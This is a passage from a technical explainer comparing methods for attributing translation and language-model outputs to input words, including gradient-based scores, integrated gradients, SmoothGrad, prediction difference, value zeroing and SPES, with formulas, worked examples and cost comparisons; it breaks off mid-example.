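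Multiplying by the embedding also has drawbacks. In the table, one entry of word A's embedding pushes the probability up and the other pushes it down by the same amount, so the score is zero although the model is sensitive to both. The score also depends on where zero lies in the input space. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note in *SmoothGrad* that if black pixels have the value 0, a map of this kind can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Similarly, a word with a very short embedding gets a low score unless its gradient is very large. If the same vector were added to every embedding and the next layer subtracted it again, the model's predictions and all the gradient norms would stay the same, but the gradient-times-input scores would change.

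The name "gradient times input" can also refer to different scores. Li and colleagues used the dot product, which they call weighted gradient, and it ranked last of their four methods. Nourbakhsh and colleagues multiplied the gradient and the embedding entry by entry, then took the L2 norm of the products. For word A, this gives 0.42 instead of 0. Positive and negative products cannot cancel in this version, but the score has no sign, so results for one version may not apply to the other.

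### Probability, log-probability and raw scores

Many programs differentiate the logarithm of the probability, because training already uses it. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \log P(y \mid c_t)}{\partial e_w} = \frac{1}{P(y \mid c_t)}\, g(w, y)$$

The factor $1/P$ is the same for every context word at one step, so it does not change their ranking under any of the three scores, but it affects comparisons between output words. It multiplies the scores by about 1.1 for a prediction with probability 0.9 and by 100 for one with probability 0.01, so a heat map of unscaled log-probability gradients looks brightest where the model assigned its output word a low probability.

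Some methods instead differentiate the logit, the raw score $z_y$ that a word receives before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. This can change the ranking, because

$$\frac{\partial \log P(y \mid c_t)}{\partial e_w} = \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial e_w} - \sum_v P(v \mid c_t)\, \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial e_w}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The logit's gradient leaves out the second term, which covers the competing words. If a source word raises the raw scores of "written", "wrote" and every other candidate equally, it has a large gradient for the logit and none for the probability.

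### Where the slope misleads

A decisive word can have a gradient close to zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though changing the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Researchers call this saturation. Gradient times input is also zero at this point, since $2 \times 0 = 0$.

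In translation, *Brief* might provide much more evidence for "letter" than the model needs. When the probability of "letter" is 0.999, every context word tends to have a small gradient, but this alone need not change the ranking, because all the scores shrink together. The ranking goes wrong when the effects of only some words have flattened out inside the network. *Brief* can then rank below *den*, which has only a slight influence but whose effect has not flattened out.

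Li, Chen and colleagues reported a failure of this kind in their own paper. Their simplest recurrent classifier correctly labelled "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, but the gradients were large only in the second clause and very small in "I hate the movie". Given the second clause alone, the model confidently labelled it positive, so the negative label must have come from the first clause. They ruled out the explanation that the signal from early words had been lost in a long computation, and concluded that first derivatives may be too rough for highly non-linear models.

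Saturation makes the estimate too small, but a steep slope can make it far too large. Suppose the probability follows an S-shaped curve, $1/(1 + \exp(-10(x - 0.9)))$, and the actual input is $x = 1$. The probability there is 0.73 and the slope is 1.97. Gradient times input therefore predicts a fall of 1.97 if the input goes to zero, but the probability can fall by at most 0.73.

Both errors come from using a local slope to estimate the effect of a word's absence. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) makes this criticism of first-derivative methods, which it says rely on the overly strong assumption that the model's score is a linear combination of its inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithful scores as those that predict the effects of a stated set of input changes within a stated tolerance. Gradient methods fail this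 condition when the changes are much larger than those a slope describes.

A further difficulty, specific to language, is that slightly moving the embedding of *Brief* produces a vector that belongs to no word, whereas slightly darkening a pixel still produces a valid image. Word embeddings are scattered points in a space of hundreds of dimensions, and the model is trained only on those points. Replacing *Brief* with *Roman* ("novel") moves the embedding a long way in one particular direction, with an estimated effect of $g \cdot (e_{Roman} - e_{Brief})$. The gradient norm instead measures the slope in the steepest direction, along which there may be no word.

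Finally, the gradient may be noisy. Smilkov and colleagues moved between two images that looked identical to a person, and found that the derivatives for a single pixel swung sharply along the way. They suggest that such swings are mostly meaningless, since nothing in ordinary training makes derivatives vary smoothly. These fluctuations can build up more in deep encoders, because the gradient passes back through every layer. Ding and colleagues found the gradients of their Transformer so noisy that *wir* had a very low score for its translation "we". However, Smilkov and colleagues allow that a noisy map may still be right, because the scattered pixels might really be central to the model's decision.

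### Averaging over noise

SmoothGrad, the repair that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting maps. For word embeddings, the smoothed gradient is

$$\hat{g}(w, y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} g(w, y)\Big|_{e + \varepsilon_k}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $e$ stands for all the embeddings, $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise and $n$ is the number of samples. Judging by eye, Smilkov and colleagues found that maps for images were clearest with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and improved little beyond 50 samples.

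Ding and colleagues used 30 samples and $\sigma = 0.15$ for translation. After smoothing, *wir* became the top source word for "we", and the Transformer's gradient-times-input maps agreed with human alignments more than attention did, having agreed much less before. With too little noise, the gradients stayed close to the original ones, and with $\sigma = 0.3$ the links were almost random. Ding and colleagues chose the noise level by checking 30 sentences against human alignments, which favours plausible maps.

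Smoothing works best on signed scores, because random positive and negative fluctuations cancel when averaged. If one takes the norm of each noisy gradient before averaging, the fluctuations can only add to the score. This may partly explain why smoothing had less consistent effects on the norm-based score that Ding and colleagues tested.

SmoothGrad averages gradients under random noise, which gives the gradient of a blurred version of the model. It therefore explains a slightly different function from the one that produced the translation. It is also still local. In the saturation example above, with $x = 2$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 would almost never bring the input below 1, where the slope begins, so the smoothed gradient would still be close to zero.

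### Adding up slopes from a baseline

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with saturation directly. It starts from a baseline, an input meant to contain no information, and moves in a straight line to the real input, collecting the slope along the way. With $b$ for the baseline embeddings, the score of word $w$ is

$$\text{IG}(w, y) = (e_w - b_w) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(y)}{\partial e_w}\bigg|_{b + \alpha(e - b)} d\alpha$$

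For the one-input network, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores of all the words add up to the probability for the real input minus the probability for the baseline, a property called completeness.

A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at $m$ points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 points enough for most networks, but used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system because it was so non-linear. At that rate, a 25-word translation needs 2,500 to 25,000 backward passes. If the scores don't add up to the total that completeness requires, $m$ is too small. In Sundararajan and colleagues' English-German example, the method attributed *Morgen* mostly to "morning"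 and *und* mostly to "and", which is plausible but is little evidence of faithfulness.

The choice of baseline is harder. For the translation system, Sundararajan and colleagues set every source embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers. They admit that a zero vector isn't a valid input to a text model, but defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms. Most points on the path don't correspond to real words either, so the method sums gradients from regions where the model has had no training data. The baseline must also either replace the prefix or leave it unchanged. If the prefix is unchanged and already makes the next word nearly certain, the source words can change the probability only a little, so the method has little to attribute to them.

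Integrated gradients moves all the words along the path together, which affects how it divides credit among them. For example, a model might output the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Both inputs are necessary, because the output is 0 if either is 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, which is smaller along the whole path. Shapley values, which add the inputs one at a time in every possible order and average the effects, give each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective.

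They nevertheless argued that their method is the only one of its type that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) restores uniqueness by requiring further properties. The mathematics is sound, but it supports the method only to the extent that one wants explanations to have those properties.

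### Stopping at the encoder's last layer

A simpler way to avoid noise from a deep encoder is not to go back through it. A layer gradient treats the encoder's final vectors as the input. With $h_j$ for the vector at source position $j$, it uses the products

$$h_{j,i}\, \frac{\partial P(y \mid c_t)}{\partial h_{j,i}}$$

for each entry $i$, which one can add up or reduce with a norm. Nourbakhsh and colleagues took the L2 norm. They chose the last layer because its vectors are what the decoder draws on, and this score was the most useful of the gradient methods in their comparison.

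A gradient taken at the encoder's output passes only through the decoder. Like an attention weight, the resulting score belongs to a position rather than a word, because the encoder mixes information across positions. This gradient also gives no scores for the prefix.

### Gradients in generative language models

Large language models such as Llama and Mistral have no separate encoder. They treat the prompt and the words already generated as one sequence, so one can take the gradient of each new word with respect to all the earlier ones. *GrAInS* (2025) still used the older methods of plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients to find influential tokens in language models and in models that also process images. It found integrated gradients the most reliable.

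Newer methods combine gradients with attention. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, propose a score called Grad-ELLM. In a given layer, let $o$ be the output of the attention unit at the current position, $v_i$ the value vector of the $i$-th token and $\lambda_i$ its attention-based weight. The score is

$$H_i = \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial z_y}{\partial o} \cdot \lambda_i v_i\right)$$

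The vector $\lambda_i v_i$ is what token $i$ adds to the attention output. Kobayashi and colleagues scored a similar vector by its length alone. When the gradient is included, a long vector counts only if it points in a direction that raises the raw score of the word being explained. ReLU then discards any evidence against that word. Huang and Chan also replace the softmax weights with the underlying similarity scores, rescaled from 0 to 1, because softmax puts too much weight on a few tokens.

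Grad-ELLM did well in tests that removed the highlighted words, but no method was consistently best in tests that kept only those words. Context mixing is also a problem for the score in every layer after the first.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) accounts for the effect of generated words on later ones. In the translation example, "written" depends on "has" in the prefix, and "has" depends on *hat*. Scoring each output word separately misses this indirect route, so the method carries scores back through the generated words to the original input. It did better than separate scoring in every one of a set of 40 faithfulness tests, by 11% on average. This suggests that much of the source's influence reaches later words through the prefix, but the gain comes from how the scores are combined, so it isn't evidence that gradients are better than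 other ways of computing them.

Layer-wise relevance propagation is related to the gradient methods. It treats the model's output score as the total relevance and passes it backwards, using a rule for each type of layer to divide the relevance among the layer's inputs. In *Major Breakthroughs in... Interpretability in Neural Machine Translation (IV)*, Ferrando describes how Voita and colleagues used it to compare the contributions of the source and the prefix in translation. Bastings and Filippova cite evidence that the method works better than gradients for text classification.

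The scores from relevance propagation depend on how a network carries out its computation, which is a weakness. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give the same output for every input, and showed that relevance propagation scores their inputs differently. Ordinary gradients are the same for both networks, because they depend only on the function a network computes. Ding and colleagues also doubted that the rules of relevance propagation were mathematically sound for attention, and chose gradients partly for that reason.

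### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Completeness is a weaker reason to trust integrated gradients than it seems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

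Even if a method satisfies completeness, an input's score does not show whether a small increase in that input would raise or lower the output. Consider two models with a single input, a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1. Both output 0 at the baseline and 0.8 at the actual input, so completeness requires both scores to be 0.8. The first model's output rises steadily between these points, while the second's climbs to 1 halfway along and is falling by the time the input reaches 1. A small further increase in the input would therefore raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

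The general proof works in the same way. For any behaviour near the actual input and any score, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both, by adjusting what happens further away, towards the baseline. A user who has only the score must choose between two hypotheses about the model's local behaviour. Let specificity be the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. The main theorem is that

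$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin also reaches the bound, so a user who relies on the score is not guaranteed to do better than chance. The theorem assumes that the models can take a wide range of piecewise linear shapes, as neural networks of reasonable size can, and that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood.

The theorem doesn't cover gradient norms, gradient times input or SmoothGrad, because none of them is complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can always detect whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change in an input. For integrated gradients, the theorem shows that the way the method divides up the total change from the baseline can't be relied on to reveal what a smaller change would do. It doesn't show that the division itself is incorrect.

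The result also concerns the worst case, and explanations of trained networks might be more reliable. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images, and used each method to infer the effects of changing single inputs. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did much better on some of the tabular datasets but were also close to chance on images. None of the datasets contained text.

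The guarantee for plain gradients is of limited use in translation, because no other word lies within a tiny distance of *Brief*. Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to decide what they want to know and then run the model on suitably changed inputs. With continuous inputs this can take many runs, roughly 20,000 in their example of detecting whether a model responds to any of ten pixels. Words are discrete, so finding out what happens to "letter" when *Brief* is missing takes only one additional run.

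## Prediction difference: removing a word and measuring the change

To find out how much "letter" depended on *Brief*, a researcher can remove *Brief*, run the model again and compare the two probabilities. This is prediction difference. Li and colleagues define the score of context word $w$ for output word $y$ as

$$\text{PD}(w, y) = P(y \mid c_t) - P(y \mid c_t \setminus w)$$

where $c_t \setminus w$ is the context without $w$. Suppose the model gives "letter" a probability of 0.90 after "She has written the". If the probability falls to 0.15 without *Brief*, then *Brief* scores 0.75. If it rises to 0.92 without *hat*, then *hat* scores −0.02, because its presence made "letter" slightly less likely.

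The score is a change in probability, so it lies between −1 and 1. The range is narrower for any single prediction, because removing a context word cannot lower the predicted word's probability below zero. If the model gives "letter" a probability of 0.30, no context word can score above 0.30.

### One pass for each missing word

The model runs once on the intact sentence and then once for each source word, with that word removed. Every pass uses the same prefix, as in teacher forcing, so each one gives probabilities for all the output words. For the five-word example, six passes fill all 25 cells of the attribution map. The same method works for prefix words. Removing "has" from the decoder's input gives new probabilities for every later word in a single pass and leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

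Because the prefix stays fixed, the score measures only a word's direct effect. Without *hat*, the model might have started with "She wrote", but the test still supplies "She has", and after "has" the probability of "written" may fall only slightly. Letting the model retranslate the shortened sentence would include the indirect effect, but the new translation might have different words in different places, with no "written" to compare.

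### Earlier uses

The idea is older than neural translation. In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko explained classifiers' decisions by simulating the absence of one input feature at a time. *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) applies this approach to images. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered parts of a picture with a grey square to test whether a classifier's output depended on the object or on its surroundings. Such methods are therefore often called occlusion.

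*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* applied the idea to language. It covers the removal of words, phrases, hidden units and single entries of word vectors. It also examines removals that improve a decision, since these show which parts of the input misled the model. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) used prediction difference on photographs and brain scans to show evidence both for and against a label.

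Li, Li and colleagues (2019) adapted Zintgraf and colleagues' method to translation in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*. They wanted a way to extract word alignments from any translation model, because attention weights gave poor alignments in many layers of a Transformer. Three of the five authors also worked on the 2020 comparison that ranked prediction difference first, so an independent replication of that result would be valuable.

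### What to put in the gap

A neural network cannot leave a word's position empty, so every version of the method must either replace the word or delete it and join the words on either side, and this choice affects the score.

Li, Li and colleagues replaced the word's embedding with zeros, leaving the other words in place, and Li and colleagues did the same in their comparison. The 2019 paper suggests that the zero vector works well because the model was exposed to the same thing in training through dropout, which sets random entries of a network's vectors to zero. The resemblance is loose, though, because ordinary dropout would practically never zero all 512 entries of an embedding in their model.

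*Leveraging Neural Machine Translation for Word Alignment* (Zouhar and Pylypenko, 2021) tried two other options, deleting the word and replacing it with the token for unknown words. Deletion moves every later word one place to the left, so the score also reflects the shift. Some deletions also damage the sentence more than others, since the example is clumsy German without *den* but has no finite verb without *hat*. The unknown token keeps the positions the same, but modern vocabularies build rare words from fragments and hardly need it, so a model may never have seen it in training. Its embedding may then be close to random.

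Another approach is to try other words in the gap and average the results:

$$P(y \mid c_t \setminus w) = \sum_{v} P(v \mid c_t \setminus w)\; P(y \mid c_t \text{ with } v \text{ in place of } w)$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary and weights each substitute $v$ by its probability in that position. Li, Li and colleagues could not compute the whole sum for a source vocabulary of up to 30,000 words, so they sampled substitutes by their frequency in the training data. Many of these would be words like *und* or *der*, which rarely fit. Averages over 50 samples matched human alignments about as well as a single zero vector did (an AER of 41.7 against 41.8 for Chinese-English), so they kept the zero vector. That test uses only the highest-scoring source word for each output word, so the other scores may have differed more.

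In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) chose substitutes that fit the sentence. They masked the word and used BERT to estimate how likely each candidate was in its place, ignoring candidates with a likelihood below 0.00001. In one example, a classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with an empty padding token lowered this to 0.890, which makes the comma look important. Replacing it with "a" gave 0.977. On film reviews, words that people had marked as neutral received an average score of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with the padding token. The lower score is more plausible, though a model can rely on a word that people consider neutral.

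Averaging over likely substitutes also changes what the score measures, because the original word is usually one of them. Suppose the model gives "She" a probability of 0.95 when the verb is *hat* and 0.05 when it is *haben*, and BERT gives *hat* a probability of 0.70 in the gap and *haben* 0.30. The average is then 0.68, so *hat* scores only 0.27, although replacing it with *haben* would lower the probability of "She" by 0.90. The score measures what *hat* adds to what BERT can predict from the other words. If the translation model cannot make the same prediction, the score partly reflects BERT rather than the translation model.

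Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, use substitutes from RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to explain generative language models. Their method starts with random scores and repeats these steps:

1. Choose 30% of the context tokens at random and replace them with RoBERTa's predictions.
2. Measure the fall $\Delta p$ in the probability of the output token.
3. Add $\text{logit}((\Delta p + 1)/2)$ to the running scores of the replaced tokens, and subtract it from the others. A fall of 0.6 adds or subtracts 1.39.
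4. Stop if the output token remains among the model's top three predictions after RoBERTa replaces the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores.

ReAGent converts the running scores with a softmax, so the final scores are all positive and cannot mark evidence against a word. The method is also random and can stop once it finds one sufficient group of tokens, so two runs on the same sentence may highlight different words.

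### Choosing what to measure

Researchers also disagree about how to compare the predictions before and after a removal. Zouhar and Pylypenko subtract log-probabilities, while Kim and colleagues subtract log-odds, where the odds are $P/(1-P)$. Kim and colleagues credit this measure to Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko. The table shows three falls in probability, using base-2 logarithms.

| Probability before and after | Difference | Difference in log-probability | Difference in log-odds |
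|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 2.58 |
| 0.10 to 0.01 | 0.09 | 3.32 | 3.46 |
| 0.999 to 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 6.79 |

Each measure ranks a different row first, so the choice of measure matters for comparisons between output words. It does not affect the ranking of context words for a single prediction, because the probability before removal is the same for every context word and all three scores rise as the probability after removal falls.

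A measure that covers the whole vocabulary can change the ranking. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *SPES*, use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_{v} P(v \mid c_t) \log \frac{P(v \mid c_t)}{P(v \mid c_t \setminus w)}$$

They argue that the probability of one token captures too little when there are thousands to choose from. Decoding programs also often keep several partial translations at once and do not always choose the top-ranked token. In their tests on speech recognition and speech translation, KL divergence gave more faithful explanations than the difference in probability. The tests removed the parts of the recording that mattered most to the sentence as a whole, which may favour a measure of total change.

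Like attention weights, the divergence has the drawback that it does not depend on the output word $y$. Suppose the model gives "written" a probability of 0.6, "sent" 0.3 and "read" 0.1, and removing a source word swaps the probabilities of "sent" and "read". The difference in probability for "written" is zero, but the divergence is 0.22 (with natural logarithms). The divergence is therefore suitable for measuring a source word's influence on the prediction as a whole, but the difference in probability is better for explaining a particular output word.

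### Damage or dependence?

A sentence with a word removed is unlike anything in the training data, so the probability of "letter" may fall because the model handles incomplete sentences poorly. Kim and colleagues point out that networks tend to make less confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs, which inflates the scores of unimportant words.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that the usual form of this complaint is too weak. They say that, for a given trained model, replacing the word undoubtedly caused the fall. Their objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but training has not shaped the model's response to inputs it was not trained on. That response depends largely on the model's random initialization and its designers' choices.

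They illustrate this with a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with a mask token always leaves the same input, a lone mask, which never occurred in training. Every explanation therefore compares the real prediction with the same arbitrary value. A translation model still has the rest of the sentence as input, but its response to a zero vector in place of a word is similarly arbitrary.

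Hase and colleagues tested five ways of removing tokens from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, taking out 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. Accuracy was highest with a mask token or with an attention mask, which stops the network from using the removed positions. With a zero vector, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower than with the mask token. Likely substitutes, which are supposed to avoid strange inputs, often gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best option. This may be because a substitute can reverse the meaning of a review, so lower accuracy doesn't prove that the inputs were strange. The mask token probably also did well partly because the pretraining of BERT and RoBERTa uses it constantly. Ordinary translation models have no such token. A researcher could hide a word with their attention masks, which normally hide the padding after short sentences, but in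 training these masks never hide a word in the middle.

Their own remedy was to add, for each training example, a copy with the same label that kept only 5% to 50% of the tokens. This lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised it by up to 22.9 points on inputs with missing tokens. The differences between the kinds of removal almost disappeared.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires a faithful explanation to predict the effects of changes to the input and to use only changes that the model's training covered, a condition the paper calls validity. By this standard, prediction difference with a zero vector is not valid for an ordinary translation model. The paper's language model, Steerling-8B, learned to reconstruct text with randomly masked tokens, so a masked word is a normal input for it. On benchmarks, it came within about 10% of the average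 of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

These remedies work only for people who can train the model. Retraining an existing translation system produces a different system, and an explanation of the new one may not apply to the old one. The validity condition also doesn't show how large the error is when a method fails it. Removing one word from a 25-word sentence is a much smaller change than the 20% to 80% that Hase and colleagues removed, so it probably does less damage, but their experiment did not measure this.

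### Two clues, or two halves of a clue

Even if a model handled gaps perfectly, removing one word at a time would give misleading scores when words are redundant. Suppose a model translates *Was hat sie geschrieben?* as "What has she written?" and is about to produce the question mark. It could rely on the German question mark or on "What" in the prefix. When either one is removed, the other may be enough, so both would score close to zero and someone reading a heat map of the scores could conclude that the model had used neither.

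The opposite happens with *Sie* and *hat*. If predicting "She" requires both the pronoun and the singular verb, removing either one eliminates the whole probability of "She", so each word's score equals that probability. The two scores then add up to twice that probability. Unlike integrated gradients, prediction difference does not make the scores add up to a fixed total.

Removing both words together shows which case applies. Let $\Delta(w)$ be the fall in probability when $w$ is missing and $\Delta(w, v)$ the fall when both are missing. Their interaction is

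$$I(w, v) = \Delta(w, v) - \Delta(w) - \Delta(v)$$

It is positive for redundant words and negative for words that the model needs together. If two words act independently, it is zero.

A sentence of 25 words has 300 pairs of words, so testing them all is practical. But three or more clues can also be redundant, and checking every combination would mean testing more than 33 million subsets. Hase and colleagues could check every subset only for short inputs, typically of ten tokens or fewer. Averaging over substitutes requires even more runs. Kim and colleagues extend their method to two missing words, but if each gap has 100 likely candidates, each pair needs 10,000 runs.

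One way around this is to search for a small group of words that is enough to preserve the prediction, without scoring every word. Hase and colleagues ran ten searches in parallel. Each started from a random group and kept a change only if it improved the result. With a limit of 1,000 passes, this method found better groups than any other they tested, and was the only one that consistently beat choosing groups at random. But if two clues are redundant, the search may return only one of them.

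Methods that remove many random words at once and average the results, such as ReAGent, also reduce the problem. When "What" is also missing, removing the German question mark visibly changes the prediction, so both clues receive some credit. The drawback is that the sentences have many more missing words.

### When a gradient can stand in for a removal

Gradient times input is a linear estimate of prediction difference with a zero vector. A longer Taylor expansion shows what the estimate leaves out:

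$$P(y \mid c_t) - P(y \mid c_t \setminus w) = g(w, y) \cdot e_w - \tfrac{1}{2}\, e_w^{\top} H e_w + \dots$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. The first term, gradient times input, is a good estimate only when the probability changes at a nearly constant rate as the embedding shrinks to zero.

Gradient times input gave the wrong answer for both one-input curves in the previous section, the one that levels off and the steep S-shaped one. Prediction difference gives the right answer for both because it measures the output with the input present and again with it removed.

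Adding up the slopes along the way also gives the exact value:

$$P(y \mid c_t) - P(y \mid c_t \setminus w) = e_w \cdot \int_0^1 g(w, y)\Big|_{\alpha e_w}\, d\alpha$$

Prediction difference is integrated gradients with only one word's embedding changing and the others fixed. Standard integrated gradients shrinks all the source embeddings together, so it measures the gradient for *Brief* when the other words' embeddings are smaller too. The two methods can therefore disagree even if both use zero vectors and compute their scores exactly.

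The same gradient also estimates the effect of swapping in another word, as with *Brief* and *Roman* earlier, so one backward pass gives rough estimates for every substitute in the vocabulary. Gradient norms, however, do not estimate the effect of any particular removal or substitution.

The accuracy of the linear estimate in a real translation model has to be measured. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* notes that ordinary training does not push a model to be close to linear over such distances. In tests on classifiers by Hase and colleagues, one search used gradients to predict which words to swap in and out of a group. With the same budget and normally trained models, it did worse than random search on all five datasets in their main results. This may be partly due to how it searched, but the gradients evidently predicted the effects of removal poorly.

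### Zeroing values inside the network

Removing a word from the input also changes how the network processes the remaining words. In the earlier example of attention weights, *geschrieben* had a weight of 0.73 and *hat* had 0.10. If *geschrieben* were deleted and the other scores stayed the same, softmax would raise the weight of *hat* to 0.37. The prediction would then change both because *geschrieben* was missing and because *hat* had more weight.

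Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, avoid this with value zeroing. Within one layer, they set the value vector of position $j$ to zero in every attention head and leave all the queries and keys as they were. The attention weights therefore stay the same, and the output of a head at position $i$ becomes

$$z_i^{\neg j} = \sum_{k \neq j} \alpha_{i,k}\, v_k$$

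The rest of the layer then runs as usual. If $\tilde{x}_i$ is the layer's normal output at position $i$ and $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ is its output with the value of $j$ set to zero, the score is the cosine distance between them:

$$C_{i,j} = 1 - \cos(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}, \tilde{x}_i)$$

Unlike attention weights or the vector lengths of Kobayashi and colleagues, value zeroing includes the effects of the feed-forward network that follows attention in each layer. Mohebbi and colleagues tested it on BERT and two similar encoders, using sentences in which one word determines a grammatical choice, such as "pictures" in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne". BERT filled in the missing word correctly 96% of the time, so it must have used the deciding word. Value zeroing assigned more importance to that word than the other methods did, while raw attention assigned it less than random scores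 would have.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues applied value zeroing to translation models and averaged the scores over layers. Used this way, it shares several of the limits of attention weights. It measures the change in a vector inside the network rather than in the output word's probability, so it gives competing output words the same explanation and doesn't distinguish evidence for a word from evidence against it. After the first layer, the value at *Sie* may also contain information from *hat*.

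### Groups of words and patches of sound

Other variants change many parts of the input at once. The method of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola sends altered versions of the input to the model and uses the responses to infer which output tokens depend on which input tokens. It represents these dependencies as a graph and divides it into groups of related input and output tokens. It needs no access to the model's internals. They tested it on a dictionary that converts spelling into pronunciation, where the correct dependencies are known, and it largely recovered them.

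SPES, the method of Fucci and colleagues, explains systems that turn speech into text. These systems read a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy a recording has at each frequency over time. Single points in it mean little, so SPES first groups neighbouring points with similar energy into patches, at three levels of detail with 400 to 600 patches per second of sound. (For longer recordings it caps the number and uses larger patches.) It then hides about half the patches at random, 20,000 times over, and records the KL divergence $r_i$ each time. The score of a point is the average divergence over the runs in which it was hidden:

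$$S = \frac{\sum_i r_i (1 - M_i)}{\sum_i (1 - M_i)}$$

where $M_i$ is 0 if run $i$ hides the point and 1 if not. For the words already written, SPES runs a separate set of 2,000 trials, setting each word's embedding to zero with a probability of 0.4.

SPES comes closer than most methods to meeting the validity condition. It hides a patch by setting it to the recording's mean energy, and the systems were trained with the same kind of masking, a standard way to make speech models more robust. The match is imperfect because training masks whole bands of time or frequency, while SPES masks scattered patches.

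*Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) applies the same procedure to the encoder's output vectors. Like a layer gradient, this measures what the decoder depends on, without accounting for how the encoder mixed information from across the audio. The equivalent in text translation would be to set the encoder's vector at *Brief* to zero.

### What it costs

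Removal methods vary widely in how much computation they need, although they have a reputation for being slow. The table lists the number of passes beyond the first forward pass for a 25-word source sentence and a 25-word translation. For SPES, it lists the published settings for one recording.

| Method | Additional passes |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | None |
| Gradient norm or gradient times input | 25 backward |
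| Prediction difference with a zero vector | 25 forward for the source, 24 for the prefix |
| Prediction difference with 50 sampled substitutes | 1,250 forward for the source |
| Integrated gradients with 100 to 1,000 points | 2,500 to 25,000 backward |
| SPES | At least 22,000 forward |

A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass and needs more memory, so the simple form of prediction difference requires about as much computation as a plain gradient. Zouhar and Pylypenko needed an average of 1.5 seconds per sentence pair with small translation models on an ordinary processor. A version that tested every pair of source and target words by also hiding each target word in turn took 46.1 seconds.

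Nourbakhsh and colleagues explain that many removal methods would have taken too long to run on their datasets. That is true of methods like SPES, but prediction difference with a zero vector needs far fewer passes than integrated gradients, which they included. Running time therefore does little to explain why they left prediction difference out of their ranking.

Prediction difference takes more computation than gradients when the input is much longer than the output, because it needs a forward pass for every context word, while gradients need a backward pass for every output word. A one-sentence summary of a 5,000-word report would require about 5,000 forward passes, compared with perhaps 25 backward passes. However, prediction difference works with any system that provides the probabilities of its output words, even without access to the model's gradients or attention weights.

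## Why the scores rank the same words differently

Attention weights, gradient norms and prediction difference measure different things, so they can disagree about which word in a sentence mattered most even without any error. Some disagreements do come from error, as when a gradient poorly estimates the effect of removing a word. The differences in what the scores measure are easiest to see in models small enough to work through by hand.

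### A large weight on a small value

Imagine a model that computes the probability of one output word from three source words. Their attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and these stay fixed whatever happens to the words. Each word's value is a single number instead of a vector: 0.1 for word 1, 4 for word 2 and 2 for word 3. The model takes the weighted sum of the values and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$:

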